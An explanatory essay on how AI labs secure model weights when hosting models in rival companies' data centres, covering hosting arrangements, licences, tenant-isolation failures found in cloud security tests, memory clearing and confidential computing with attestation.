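The fourth option is colocation, in which the landlord runs the building, power, cooling and outer doors, and the lab brings the servers. The lab chooses the firmware, puts the management controllers on its own network and decides who replaces a failed part. The landlord can still turn off the electricity, and its guards may have a key to the room. But landlords are much easier to find than cloud companies with a third of a gigawatt of working chips, so the lab can pick one that doesn't build models.

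Anthropic Direct, Anthropic's plan for its own data centres, may end up close to this. Anthropic is also obtaining TPUs, the AI chips designed by its competitor Google, outside Google's cloud. In April 2026, Google Cloud (2026) announced that new capacity for Anthropic would come partly through its cloud services and partly as TPUs supplied through the chip company Broadcom. According to Parekh, a draft of Anthropic's prospectus put the Broadcom portion at more than $160 billion, which is more than Anthropic's commitment to Google Cloud. TPUs supplied through Broadcom need not be in a Google building or under Google's administrators, although Anthropic would still be trusting Google's chip design.

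The drawback of owning the machines is that a lab has to order chips, find power and hire staff long before it can serve any requests.

### When the host has a right to the weights

In the arrangements described so far, the host holds the weights only to run them for the lab. A host may also hold them because a contract gives it rights to the model. A licence, which determines who may use the weights and for what, is independent of custody, which depends on who has copies and can decrypt them.

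Microsoft operates both the servers and the service for OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's data-privacy documentation, it hosts the models in its own Azure environment, they don't interact with any service OpenAI operates, and OpenAI doesn't receive customers' prompts. Day-to-day operation resembles Amazon Bedrock's, but Microsoft also has a licence to the models.

OpenAI described the scope of that licence in October 2025. Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that broadly matches human abilities. Its rights to "research IP", the confidential methods behind the models, last until 2030 or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first. Research IP includes models that OpenAI keeps for internal use but otherwise excludes model weights, architecture and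 inference code, so Microsoft keeps its rights to those through 2032.

Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* that its licence still runs through 2032 but is now non-exclusive, and that OpenAI may serve all its products on any cloud. OpenAI can therefore license the same models to others, but this doesn't by itself reduce what Microsoft may do. The April announcement doesn't mention the October definition of research IP, so it is reasonable to infer, but not confirmed, that Microsoft keeps its right to the weights and architecture.

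If a licence already entitles Microsoft to OpenAI's weights, OpenAI gains little from technical barriers against Microsoft's executives. It still has to worry about theft by Microsoft insiders or outside attackers, and it depends on Microsoft's security to protect Microsoft's copy. Other labs should take care that a hosting contract doesn't accidentally license the host to use the weights it stores, for instance through a broad right to use the lab's materials to "improve" the host's services.

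### One model, several sites

OpenAI's models have spread beyond Microsoft, and Amazon and Google now offer them to their own customers. In February 2026, OpenAI said it would buy two gigawatts' worth of Trainium, Amazon's AI chip (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

A model that runs at several sites is slightly less secure than it is at the weakest of them. If the yearly chance of theft at each site is p₁, p₂ and so on, and the sites are independent, the chance of losing the weights somewhere is

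1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Suppose a lab has three strong sites with a 1% risk each and one weak site with a 5% risk. These figures are invented because nobody has good ones. The total risk is about 7.8%. Halving the risk at the weak site would reduce the total to 5.4%. To get the same reduction from the strong sites, the lab would have to cut the risk at all three by almost nine tenths.

A determined attacker increases the imbalance. Someone who wants this particular model will look for the easiest site to attack, and extra security at the others won't help. The sites also aren't fully independent, since one flaw in the lab's own software could expose the weights at all of them.

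Anthropic told Habryka that it applies the same standard in every cloud. This is sensible, but a lab can enforce its standard only on the layers it runs. When the host runs the service, those layers may be only the software the lab delivered.

### Why labs accept the extra risk

The most pressing reason is capacity. Anthropic runs Claude on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs. It presents using all three as a deliberate strategy, and it could hardly have met growing demand from one supplier.

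A lab that refuses to hand its model to the host will also lose some business. Google says thousands of customers use Claude through Google Cloud, and many organisations find it easier to buy from a cloud they have already approved. InfoQ (2026) quoted an engineer who expected German companies to object to Claude on Azure because Anthropic operates it, and who found OpenAI's Microsoft-run models much easier to get approved. Some customers also need their data to stay in one part of the world.

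The last argument is resilience. If one region runs short of chips, Google can redirect Claude requests to another, for example from Iowa to Belgium (Larbi and Nardini, 2026, *Claude at scale on Google Cloud*). Anthropic keeps separate pools of capacity for its own service, for Bedrock and for Claude Platform on AWS, and customers can switch between them. Using several hosts also protects a lab if one of them decides to cut it off.

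Each added site improves resilience less than the one before. If each site is down 1% of the time, independently, two sites are both down 0.01% of the time and three are all down 0.0001% of the time. Customers would notice almost no improvement from the third site, but it adds as much risk of theft as the second did. The surviving sites also need spare chips to take over the traffic, and a lab short of capacity has few. Resilience is therefore a good reason to have a second host, and perhaps a third, but a lab with five needs to justify the rest by the capacity or customers they bring.

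When requests move automatically between regions, a region can take over quickly only if it already has the weights or can fetch them fast. A contract with one cloud may therefore put copies in many buildings, and the lab should ask for a list of those buildings.

### Deciding which models go where

A lab can choose which models to send to each site. Anthropic's range on Foundry may be an example. The Azure-hosted option includes recent Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, while the most capable models, Fable and Mythos, run only on Anthropic's own infrastructure.

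Security is probably not the reason for the gaps on Azure, which look more like engineering work that Anthropic hasn't finished. Several older and weaker models, such as Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, are also missing from Azure. In *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, Anthropic says it wants both options to offer the same models eventually. Fable 5 and 5.1 are also on sale through Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform, where competitors run them.

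A lab that did want to place models by risk could compare the extra profit from a site with the expected loss from theft there. If a new site adds 2 percentage points to the yearly risk of theft, and losing the newest model would cost $20 billion, the site has to bring in at least $400 million a year in extra profit to justify the risk. For an older model whose theft would cost $1 billion, $20 million is enough. The estimates will be rough, but they support a simple policy of putting the newest model in a few well-protected sites first, then in weaker ones once a successor has replaced it.

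That calculation includes only the lab's losses. If a stolen model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, most of the harm would fall on other people, and the lab's extra revenue would not make up for it. For such models, the lab should set a minimum standard of protection and keep them off any site that falls short, however profitable the site would be.

A small, cheap model may share its architecture with the lab's largest one, so placing it at a poorly secured site can still give a competitor valuable information. A lab should also sort models by their weights rather than by product name. If a restricted product and a public one use the same weights with different filters, a thief who steals the public product's weights also has the restricted product's.

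### The four arrangements side by side

The table assumes that the host has no licence to the model and that no special hardware protects the weights in memory.

| | Host-run service | Host's virtual machines | Whole servers or building | Lab's machines in rented space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who holds copies of the weights** | The host; the lab can't reach them once delivered | The lab, on disks and memory that the host's systems can copy | The lab, on hardware that the host owns | The lab, on its own hardware |
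| **Who has administrator rights** | The host | The lab inside the machines; the host beneath them | The lab from the operating system up; usually the host for firmware and management controllers | The lab; the landlord only for the building |
| **Who sees prompts** | The host, within its own rules; the lab only if the service shares them | The lab; the host if it abuses its access | The lab; the host only by tampering with hardware, firmware or the network | The lab; the landlord only by physical intrusion |
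| **Who can switch the service off** | The host; the lab only through the contract | Both | Both | The lab; the landlord by cutting power or access |
| **Main reason to choose it** | Customers who already buy from the host | Fast start, with the lab in charge of its software | Large capacity with fewer of the host's people involved | Most control, for a lab that can wait |

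## Separating the lab's machines from the host's staff and other customers

A lab that runs its own service in a rival's data centre relies on tenant isolation, the barriers that keep its work away from the host's staff and other customers. A lab can have a well-protected virtual machine and still send its traffic over a network that other customers can explore. Because the barriers fail independently, an engineer checks them one by one, starting with who can log in and ending with what stays in memory after the lab has left.

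Much of the public evidence about failures comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates companies that rent out GPUs. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes the firm's tests of 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July. The testers had ordinary customer access and looked only for publicly known flaws and bad settings. Most of the clusters were managed, meaning the provider installs and runs much of the software. Frontier labs usually rent bare metal instead, so some of the failures would not affect them directly.

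### Operators and virtual machines

On a conventional virtualised server, the hypervisor works alongside a general-purpose operating system that handles disks, networking and administration for all the virtual machines. The host's engineers can log in to that system to fix faults, and from there they can usually read the memory of any virtual machine on the server.

AWS set out to remove this login with its Nitro System, launched in 2017. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes the design:

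1. Each server contains Nitro Cards, which are small separate computers. They handle storage, networking and management, and leave the main board to the customer's work.
2. A minimal hypervisor divides up the main board's processors and memory and assigns accelerators to virtual machines. It has no command line, network software or general-purpose file system, so there is nothing to log in to.
3. Operators manage the server by sending commands to the main card, which authenticates and logs each one.
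4. The cards encrypt stored data and, on newer servers, network traffic. The keys exist unencrypted only in the cards' own memory, where neither operators nor customers can read them.

AWS says none of the permitted commands returns customer data, even to its most privileged operators. The design makes some faults harder to diagnose. When engineers can't solve a problem from outside, they have to reproduce it with the customer on separate test hardware. AWS also says, in a statement quoted by AWSInsider (2024), that no employee can access data that customers send to a GPU or to Amazon's Trainium chips on Nitro servers.

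Nitro is a strong defence against a rogue administrator but a weaker one against Amazon's management. AWS writes the cards' firmware and can update it with signed packages while customers' machines are running. An executive who could get a malicious package written and signed might add the access that the design leaves out. Preventing this would depend on Amazon's internal controls and its engineers' willingness to refuse, not on the hardware. Nitro also can't stop the Bedrock team from accessing a model that the team runs, because that team is the tenant of those machines.

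AWS has since moved control over virtual machines' memory into a small component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, and proved mathematically that it stops unauthorised parties from reading or altering a virtual machine's private data. The computer-checked proof runs to 330,000 lines, according to *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026). But it covers only servers with Graviton5, one of Amazon's own general-purpose processors, and only the commands that start, run and stop a virtual machine (Saidi, *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*). The proof also assumes that the hardware works correctly. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Becker, Chong and colleagues, 2026) mentions extending the work to PCI devices, the category that includes most accelerators. The proof may therefore not yet cover the servers running a lab's model.

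At one neocloud cluster in the SemiAnalysis tests, the provider confirmed that its own key gave administrator access to every machine without a password. An employee or intruder with that key could have read anything in memory on any of them. A lab can avoid this by removing the host's keys from its machines and approving any access case by case. Nanos and colleagues report that frontier labs generally let a neocloud's operators view the lab's systems but not change them.

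### Containers and shared GPU software

A container packages a program with the files it needs and runs it on the server's existing operating system. Each virtual machine has its own operating system, but containers on the same server share one. Sharing lets containers start quickly and use fewer computing resources, but a single flaw in the shared operating system can expose every customer on the server.

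The security company Wiz found such a flaw in Nvidia's container toolkit, the software that connects containers to GPUs, and reported it to Nvidia in May 2025. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* traces the flaw to a helper program that had full privileges on the server and accepted settings from the container it was preparing. A malicious container could use those settings to take control of the server, including every other customer's data and models there. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. Nvidia published a fix in July 2025, and operators who couldn't update at once could switch off the helper.

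A year later, several providers in the SemiAnalysis tests still hadn't installed the fix. The testers escaped from their containers and took over the operating system underneath. At these providers, that system ran inside a virtual machine, which limited the damage. The testers didn't try to break out of the virtual machine, so the result supports having a second barrier but doesn't show how strong it was. Wiz also advises against relying on containers alone to separate customers.

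Another provider had no such second barrier. It used Kubernetes, a system that assigns containers to servers, and ran a single set of Kubernetes controls for several customers, against its software vendor's advice. The software was more than two years out of date, and the rules limiting traffic between customers did not work properly. In an afternoon, the testers built an attack that ran their code inside a second customer account, which they also owned. The same machines also served a company selling access to AI models. The provider fixed the problem after several months of reminders, mainly by upgrading the software.

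A lab can avoid this class of attack by never sharing an operating system with another customer. It will probably still use containers to organise its own software, in which case it has to install fixes like Nvidia's itself. Without those fixes, an attacker who gets into one of the lab's containers can take over the server.

Barriers against other customers don't protect the lab from flaws in the program that answers its users' requests. In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a known flaw in older versions of vLLM, a popular program for running models, to make one user's name appear in another user's answer. The same flaw let an attacker run code inside vLLM, which must be able to use the weights.

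### Bare metal, firmware and management controllers

If a lab rents bare-metal servers, attackers can't reach the weights through a hypervisor, but a hypervisor also protects the hardware from customers. Without one, each customer has administrator access to a physical machine and may be able to rewrite its firmware, so the lab could receive a server that an earlier customer has tampered with.

The management controller also becomes the host's main way to access the machine remotely. An operator who uses it to restart the server clears the decrypted weights from memory, but could plant software that steals the weights when the lab next loads them.

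In 2019 the firmware security company Eclypsium showed that one customer's firmware changes could remain on a server in IBM's cloud when the next customer rented it. Its researchers rented a bare-metal server, made a harmless change to the management controller's firmware, returned the server and rented it again. The change was still there because IBM had not reinstalled that firmware between customers. An attacker could have left a harmful change instead. IBM responded by reinstalling the controllers' firmware, erasing their logs and changing their passwords before giving a server to another customer.

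AWS deals with the problem in hardware, using a Nitro Security Chip on the main board that stops the processors from rewriting firmware, even on bare metal. When the server starts, the chip holds the processors and any management controller in reset until the main Nitro Card has checked their firmware. The chip also sits on the fast connection between the management controller and the processors, so AWS can block traffic there. These measures protect the lab from previous customers, but AWS still decides which firmware counts as genuine.

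Some neoclouds had skipped much simpler precautions. The SemiAnalysis testers found management networks that customers could reach, where they could see information about other customers' machines. Some providers also passed machines from one customer to the next without reinstalling everything. Wiping the disks is not enough, because firmware is stored on separate chips.

Before loading any weights onto a rented server, a lab can ask for the following:

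1. The host reinstalls the firmware on the main board, management controller, drives, network cards and accelerators, using files signed by their manufacturers.
2. The host replaces every management password and key, and disables remote functions that nobody needs.
3. The lab compares the installed versions with its own approved list. Altered firmware can give false answers about itself, so the lab should prefer attestation from a separate security chip where the server has one.
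4. The host puts the management controllers on a network that other customers and most of its own staff can't reach, and sends the lab a log of every connection.
5. Both companies repeat the checks after each repair, since a replacement part brings its own firmware.

### Ethernet, InfiniBand and NVLink

A large AI cluster has several networks besides the management network, and each needs its own kind of separation. Ethernet usually connects the servers to storage and the outside world. InfiniBand, or a fast form of Ethernet, carries traffic between the servers that jointly run or train a model. NVLink connects GPUs within a server or, in newer designs, across a whole rack.

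On Ethernet, the host labels each customer's traffic, commonly with a VLAN or VXLAN, and the switches deliver it only to machines with the same label. The SemiAnalysis testers found clusters where the provider had set up neither, so one customer could see details of others. A lab can limit the damage by encrypting its Ethernet traffic, whether or not the host's cards already do so.

InfiniBand uses partition keys for the same purpose. A machine can communicate only with machines that hold a matching key. Other keys act more like passwords, and prevent a customer's machine from changing the network's settings or requesting a full list of the machines on it. The testers found mistakes in these keys at two providers:

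- One provider had created a separate partition for the testers but left the default partition active and misconfigured the key protecting the network's directory. The testers could list 532 machines and connections, including other customers' machines. They stopped there and told the provider to close the default partition and change the directory key.
- Another had put the testers' machines in both a private partition and the default one, and had set no key to protect the network's settings. The testers could see 80 machines, although their own four could not reach one another in a basic connection test. The provider blamed the rush to hand over the cluster.

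The testers saw names and addresses in these cases, not other customers' data. But InfiniBand lets one server read another's memory directly, without involving the second server's operating system. Further keys restrict this, so a partition error leaves the lab relying on those keys. Partition keys don't encrypt anything, and the host, which assigns them, can add its own machine to the lab's partition.

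NVLink needs the most care because it connects the memories that hold the decrypted weights. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) warn in *CLOAKLM* that another customer's GPU on the same NVLink network might be able to reach its neighbours' memory without touching the lab's software. They identify this as a weakness in shared designs and do not report a theft from a commercial cloud. The simplest defence is to rent every GPU on the network. In Nvidia's GB200 racks that means all 72, and a lab should rent them all even if it needs only half. Together they have more than 13 terabytes of memory, enough for several copies of a model with a trillion one-byte weights.

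### The network cards that enforce the separation

Many data centres built to Nvidia's designs use a data processing unit (DPU) for network separation. A DPU is a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. It runs the firewall and controls where each customer's traffic can go. A customer's machine is supposed to send traffic through the DPU without being able to change the DPU's settings.

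Nvidia's BlueField DPUs trust the server's administrator by default. That makes sense in a company's own data centre, but on rented bare metal the administrator is the customer whom the DPU is supposed to restrict. Nanos and colleagues found at least one server where they could reach the DPU's management connection from inside a customer's account. An attacker who took over the card through that connection might be able to change the rules separating customers. Any changes could outlast the rental, because reinstalling the server's operating system does not change the DPU's own software.

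The host can fix this by putting the DPU into what Nvidia calls zero-trust mode, which closes that connection and stops the server from rewriting the DPU's firmware. The host should also reinstall the DPU's software between customers. Neither measure protects the lab from the host, which still controls the DPU that handles the lab's traffic. A lab should encrypt anything sensitive before it reaches the DPU, or ask to run the DPUs itself if it rents the whole cluster.

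### Storage, backups and monitoring

Shared storage holds the weights before the lab's servers load them. The host separates customers by giving each its own volumes, which work like private disks, and by keeping storage traffic on separate networks. The SemiAnalysis testers found that some storage servers did not enforce the access rules on volumes. They also found that some customers could reach the underlying storage network, which the private networks built on top of it should have hidden.

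If the lab encrypts the weights before uploading them and keeps the key elsewhere, another customer who reaches the volume gets only unreadable files. This also protects backups, provided that decrypted weights are never written to disk. The operating system may write them there when it saves a crashed program's memory to a file, or when it runs short of memory and moves some of the contents to disk. The lab should turn both features off on machines that handle weights, and ask the host not to take automatic copies of its volumes.

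Drives also need protection after they fail or are retired. AWS keeps storage devices under its control until it has securely erased or destroyed them, according to its *Nitro System security in context*. On leased servers, the lab can require the host to destroy failed drives on site while a lab employee watches.

Monitoring systems don't normally contain weights, but they can reveal a lot about the lab. One provider gave each customer a dashboard meant to show only that customer's machines, but the dashboard collected its data with an access key that could read every customer's records. The testers used the key to see records for banks, research institutions and a national intelligence agency, including GPU activity, project names and how many requests some customers' AI models were handling.

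A competitor could use such data to estimate demand for the lab's models or notice when the lab starts a large training run. Anthropic warned shareholders of this kind of risk when it said that its suppliers might gain insight into its operations. The lab should keep detailed measurements in its own system and send the host only what its technicians need, such as temperatures and hardware faults.

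### What stays in memory when the lab leaves

A GPU's main memory keeps its contents until something overwrites them or the power goes off. If the lab returns a server without clearing it, the next user may find the weights still there. Copied memory would be fairly easy to interpret, because serving software usually stores weights in long, regular blocks. Jain and colleagues explain that a thief could use this pattern to identify the model's layers without the lab's records of where everything is stored.

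GPU makers' software normally prevents one program from reading data another has left in the GPU's memory, but it has failed. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed a flaw called LeftoverLocals in GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. These chips did not clear a small working memory between programs, and the researchers used the leftover data to reconstruct a chatbot's answers. The fix was to clear that memory each time. Nvidia said its GPUs were not affected, and the flaw did not involve the main memory, where a model's weights are stored.

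A lab has no reason to depend on the host to clear a machine's memory, because an H100 can overwrite its whole memory in well under a second. The lab's software should do this, and clear the server's main memory, whenever the lab gives up a machine. The host should then cut the power completely before anyone else uses the server.

A machine that fails before the software can clear its memory is harder to handle. The lab can ask for the power to stay off for a minimum time before a technician moves the board. Drives keep their contents without power, so they need to be encrypted or destroyed.

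### What hyperscalers and neoclouds promise

The most important difference between AWS's promises and those of two leading neoclouds is that AWS's cover its own staff. AWS promises that its operators can't read customers' memory, and Wilson says the restriction is also in its service terms. Nebius' *Security you can rely on* describes private networks, separation on InfiniBand and separate virtual machines for each customer's Kubernetes cluster. CoreWeave's *SemiAnalysis’s Platinum ClusterMAX™ Rating* lists attack testing, network isolation and programmes that give it early notice of newly discovered flaws. The two neoclouds' measures mainly protect customers from outsiders and from one another. A lab renting from a rival also needs a promise about the host's staff, and may have to negotiate one.

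The other big clouds build some comparable hardware. Google and Microsoft also move storage and network work onto separate cards, and Oracle designed its servers to reinstall firmware between customers. Hyperscalers also generally have more practice than neoclouds at finding and fixing flaws. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all publish rules for outside researchers who report flaws. Nanos and colleagues knew of only one neocloud, Together, that paid for such reports. Only a handful of the neoclouds they tested tracked new security warnings automatically, and most of the others installed fixes monthly or less often.

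Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, said that only one of several leading neoclouds had safeguards good enough for the work of Databricks' customers, and that others lacked a "basic understanding of tenant isolation mechanisms". Prior (2026), in *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds*, infers that the exception was Nebius, which Databricks had chosen as a supplier. Wendell did not publish the evaluation, so his account is useful mainly as support for the SemiAnalysis tests.

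SemiAnalysis's general ratings are less useful to a lab choosing a host. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reviewed 77 providers in September and gave medals to only 19 of the neoclouds. Nebius joined CoreWeave, which had been alone in the top tier in the November 2025 edition. Google Cloud joined Oracle in the second tier, and Microsoft's Azure moved to the third.

Security is one of ten categories in these ratings, which also include performance and reliability. The ratings cover managed clusters, not bare metal. A high rating does not guarantee current software. When Azure was still in the second tier, one of its test clusters ran an Nvidia driver older than the minimum secure version.

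The type of service can matter more to a lab than the provider's rank. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0 Gold* contrasts CoreWeave's bare metal on long reservations with Nebius' more flexible service. Long reservations mean that fewer other customers use the machines before and after the lab. With virtual machines, the provider can use a hypervisor to protect firmware, but the lab then has to trust the people who run the hypervisor.

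SpaceX is more like a neocloud than a hyperscaler in this respect. There was little need for barriers between customers at Colossus 1 while xAI was its only user. SpaceX would have had to add them when it began renting machines to others, unless it rented out a whole site.

### When the lab rents the whole site

Renting a whole site, as Anthropic does at Colossus 1, removes the other customers. A mistake in an InfiniBand partition then exposes the lab's machines only to each other, no other customer's containers run on its servers, and nobody else uses the machines after the first day of the rental. The lab should still treat that first day as a change of tenant and have all the firmware reinstalled, because xAI's engineers ran the site before Anthropic did.

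Even when the lab is the only customer in the building, the host's staff remain. They may still run the management controllers, switches and repair service, and an engineer who had administrator access when the site trained Grok may still have it. The absence of other customers can make misuse harder to notice if the lab assumes that everyone inside is working on its behalf. At handover, the lab should ask SpaceX to cancel every existing account and key and issue new ones only to named people.

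At Colossus 2, where the host also works on Grok, the two companies may share systems too. Neither appears to have said publicly which ones. A data centre with two large users commonly has several systems that serve both:

| Shared system | What the host's staff could do with it | What the lab can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Management network | Restart servers or replace their firmware | A separate network and accounts, with logs sent to the lab |
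| Installation servers, which load operating systems and firmware | Put altered software on many machines at once | The lab's own installation servers, and files that only the lab can sign |
| Switches and DPUs | Copy traffic, or connect another machine to the lab's network | Lab-run settings, encrypted traffic and, ideally, separate switches |
| Storage | Copy or delete files | Separate storage, with files encrypted before upload |
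| Monitoring | Learn how much the lab uses its machines, and for what | Only the data needed for repairs |
| Spare parts and repair benches | Examine drives and boards from the lab's servers | Separate spares, and destruction of failed drives on site |
| Technicians | Work on both companies' machines in one shift | A named team that does not also work on Grok |

If the lab can't get everything in the right-hand column, it should start with the management network and the installation servers. A single employee could use either one to change the software on thousands of machines without entering the building. Separate technicians come next, because someone who works on both sides can carry parts and knowledge between them. Monitoring can wait if the lab accepts that SpaceX will learn how busy the lab's machines are, which SpaceX could estimate anyway from the electricity they use.

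## Protecting the weights while the model runs

Separate networks, clean firmware and restricted logins all depend on the host following its own rules. Confidential computing is meant to protect the decrypted weights even if the host's staff break those rules. It blocks the rest of the server from accessing the memory of the main processor and the accelerator, and attestation lets the lab check remotely that this protection is in place.

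### From power-on to a signed report

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain how Nvidia's GPUs fit into this arrangement. The whole process has five steps:

1. The main processor creates a virtual machine for the lab, in memory that it encrypts with keys the hypervisor never has. Intel calls its version Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. Both also guard against a hypervisor that tampers with the memory, for instance by putting back old contents. The result is a confidential virtual machine.
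2. As that machine starts, the hardware takes a hash of each piece of software before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the software changes. The hardware folds each one into a running value: new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next component), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Software can add to this value but can't set it, so the final result is right only if the right components started in the right order. Engineers call this measured boot.
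3. The GPU starts in its confidential mode. It runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, blocks the rest of the server from its protected memory, and turns off the profiling tools that could leak what it is doing.
4. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on encryption keys for the link between them. The virtual machine then leaves encrypted data in a patch of ordinary shared memory, known as a bounce buffer, and the GPU fetches the data and decrypts it internally. The host can read the bounce buffer but finds only scrambled data there.
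5. The processor and the GPU each sign a report of their measurements, using keys that trace back to their manufacturers. The lab's verifier checks the signatures and compares the measurements with its approved list. If everything matches, the lab's key service releases the key for the weights.

The virtual machine can now decrypt the weights in its own protected memory, re-encrypt them and send them to the GPU. An administrator watching the server would only ever see them encrypted.

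A newer standard, TDISP, removes the bounce buffer by letting the GPU exchange data directly with the confidential virtual machine while the link hardware encrypts the data. The processor, the GPU and any switch between them must all support TDISP.

### What the signed report proves

A valid attestation proves that a chip with a genuine manufacturer's key signed a set of measurements. If the lab trusts the manufacturer and nobody has extracted the key, it can conclude that the chip is the stated model, that its firmware is a known version with confidential mode on and debugging off, and that the virtual machine started from exactly the software the lab approved. The lab also has to put a fresh random number in each request and check that the signed reply contains it. Otherwise the host could send an old report from a machine that has since changed.

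The approved software may have a security flaw and still pass the check, which only compares hashes. The flaw in older versions of vLLM that let an attacker run code inside the serving program would work just as well in a confidential virtual machine, where that program can use the decrypted weights. The measurements also cover only how the machine started, so they would not reveal a later break-in.

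Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what the company's confidential virtual machines protect against and what they leave to trust. They protect against a host administrator who tries to read the machine's memory, an attacker who looks for unencrypted weights on a disk, and ordinary debugging tools. They don't protect against any of the following:

- a malicious or badly written program inside the virtual machine
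- an application that logs the data it handles
- a corrupt administrator of the attestation or key-release service
- side channels, meaning clues such as timing that leak information indirectly
- physical attack
- a host that cuts the power, blocks the network or refuses to start the machine

The attestation report doesn't show where the chip is. A host could move a genuine server from the data hall to a workbench, start it there and get the same measurements.

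When the host is a rival, it matters who signs the attestation report. With an Intel or AMD processor and an Nvidia GPU, the signatures come from the chipmakers, which don't own the data centre. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines on AWS servers, get their attestation from Amazon's own Nitro system. A developer guarding against Amazon's management would therefore be relying on Amazon's own word, since a company that controls the signing system could in principle sign a false report.

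It also matters who compiles the software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that even if the lab and the host have both read the source code, the compiled program may contain code that isn't in it. If the host compiles the program, the lab can't be sure that the program doesn't copy out the weights. A lab that runs its own service can compile the program itself. If the host runs the service, the lab and the host can use a reproducible build, in which each compiles the same source code separately and checks that the resulting files are identical.

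### Two ways to protect the accelerator

A confidential virtual machine on the main processor is not enough to protect the weights, because the matrix multiplications run on the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs that extend the protection to the accelerator.

One approach is to give the accelerator its own trusted execution environment. The accelerator receives encrypted weights, decrypts them internally and encrypts whatever it sends out. The simplest version needs no other protected hardware, because only the accelerator can get the key and the main processor passes along data it can't read. In the other version, a protected program on the main processor decrypts the weights and then re-encrypts them for the accelerator. Nvidia's GPUs work this way, so a serious flaw in Intel's or AMD's protection could expose the weights even if Nvidia's is sound.

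The second design is for accelerators without such support. The lab attaches the accelerator to a protected area on the main processor and tries to keep anything else from reaching the accelerator. For example, the hardware might let only certain processor cores communicate with the accelerator, or the lab might make a whole virtual machine the protected area and assign the accelerator to it. The virtual machine option is easier to build, but it puts an entire operating system, and any flaws it has, inside the protected area.

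Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the second design "not airtight". The weights cross from the processor to the accelerator unencrypted, and the accelerator needs some other way to isolate its memory and disable its debugging tools. Jang's early 2026 survey, *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, places AMD's Instinct GPUs in this group. They can join an AMD confidential virtual machine over an encrypted link, which closes one of these gaps, but they have no protected environment of their own.

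Both designs treat the accelerator as a single device. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the connections between accelerators out of scope, although a frontier model needs many of them. How well those connections are protected depends on the chip.

### Anthropic's secure loader

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a post that accompanied the white paper, outlines a system close to the second design. Anthropic chose this approach because some of its accelerators did not fully support confidential computing.

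Most of the software that runs Claude stays outside the protected area, where engineers can change it often. A small program called the loader runs on a separate virtual machine and is the only part that handles decrypted weights. It accepts encrypted data, decrypts it, sends it to the accelerator and returns encrypted results. The rest of the system uses the loader as if it were an accelerator.

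The loader also lets the real accelerator run only programs signed by Anthropic's build server. Otherwise, an intruder could send the accelerator a program that copies the weights into its output. The build process ensures that several engineers have reviewed the code. A security chip on the server, called a trusted platform module (TPM), measures the loader as it starts, and Anthropic's key server checks the result before releasing any keys.

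This would do a lot to stop an outsider who breaks into the serving software, or a single dishonest engineer at Anthropic. It would do much less to stop the host, which may run the hypervisor that keeps the loader's virtual machine separate from everything else. Anthropic acknowledged that the technology for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator was not yet well established. In the meantime, it would rely on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the building.

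That admission supports part of Habryka's argument from later the same year. The post shows that Anthropic's mid-2025 design left the hosts to guard two of the main routes to the weights, though the post doesn't describe the data centres that run Claude.

Anthropic presented the loader as research, calling the post "just a sketch" and saying it was too early to forecast what designs or features would result. It said it was working on such a system for its own use but didn't claim to have deployed one. It was also considering two further safeguards for the loader. One would cap the data leaving any server that holds decrypted weights, and the other would prevent the model from running without a signature from a safety filter.

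### Which chips support it

Support varies widely among the chips labs run their models on. The table shows support as of late 2026, except for the Google and Amazon rows, which are based on Jang's survey.

| Hardware | Confidential mode on the accelerator | Traffic between accelerators | Accelerator memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 (Hopper) | Yes, for one GPU or a group of eight, with a suitable Intel or AMD processor | Not encrypted within the group of eight | Closed to outside access, not encrypted |
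| Nvidia HGX B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | Yes, for up to eight GPUs, with a suitable Intel or AMD processor | Encrypted | Closed to outside access; probably not encrypted |
| Nvidia GB200 and GB300 racks (Blackwell with Grace processors) | Absent from Nvidia's lists, though one server maker advertises it | Unclear | Unclear |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | Yes, for the whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors | Encrypted | "Protected", with no clear statement that it is encrypted |
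| Google TPUs | No | No public claim of encryption | No documented encryption |
| Amazon Trainium | No equivalent found; the Nitro System isolates the server | No public claim of encryption | No documented encryption |

Nvidia's Protected PCIe mode for Hopper places eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them in one confidential virtual machine. It leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted to save time. Attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs, so the lab can check that the host hasn't reconfigured them. During inference, the weights mostly stay in GPU memory and the GPUs exchange intermediate results. Someone who tapped the links between GPUs would therefore learn more about users' requests than about the weights, unless the lab's software also used those links to distribute the weights at the start.

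Blackwell encrypts this traffic. Nvidia names three Blackwell products with confidential computing: the HGX B200 and HGX B300, which are servers with eight linked GPUs, and the RTX PRO 6000, a card for workstations and servers.

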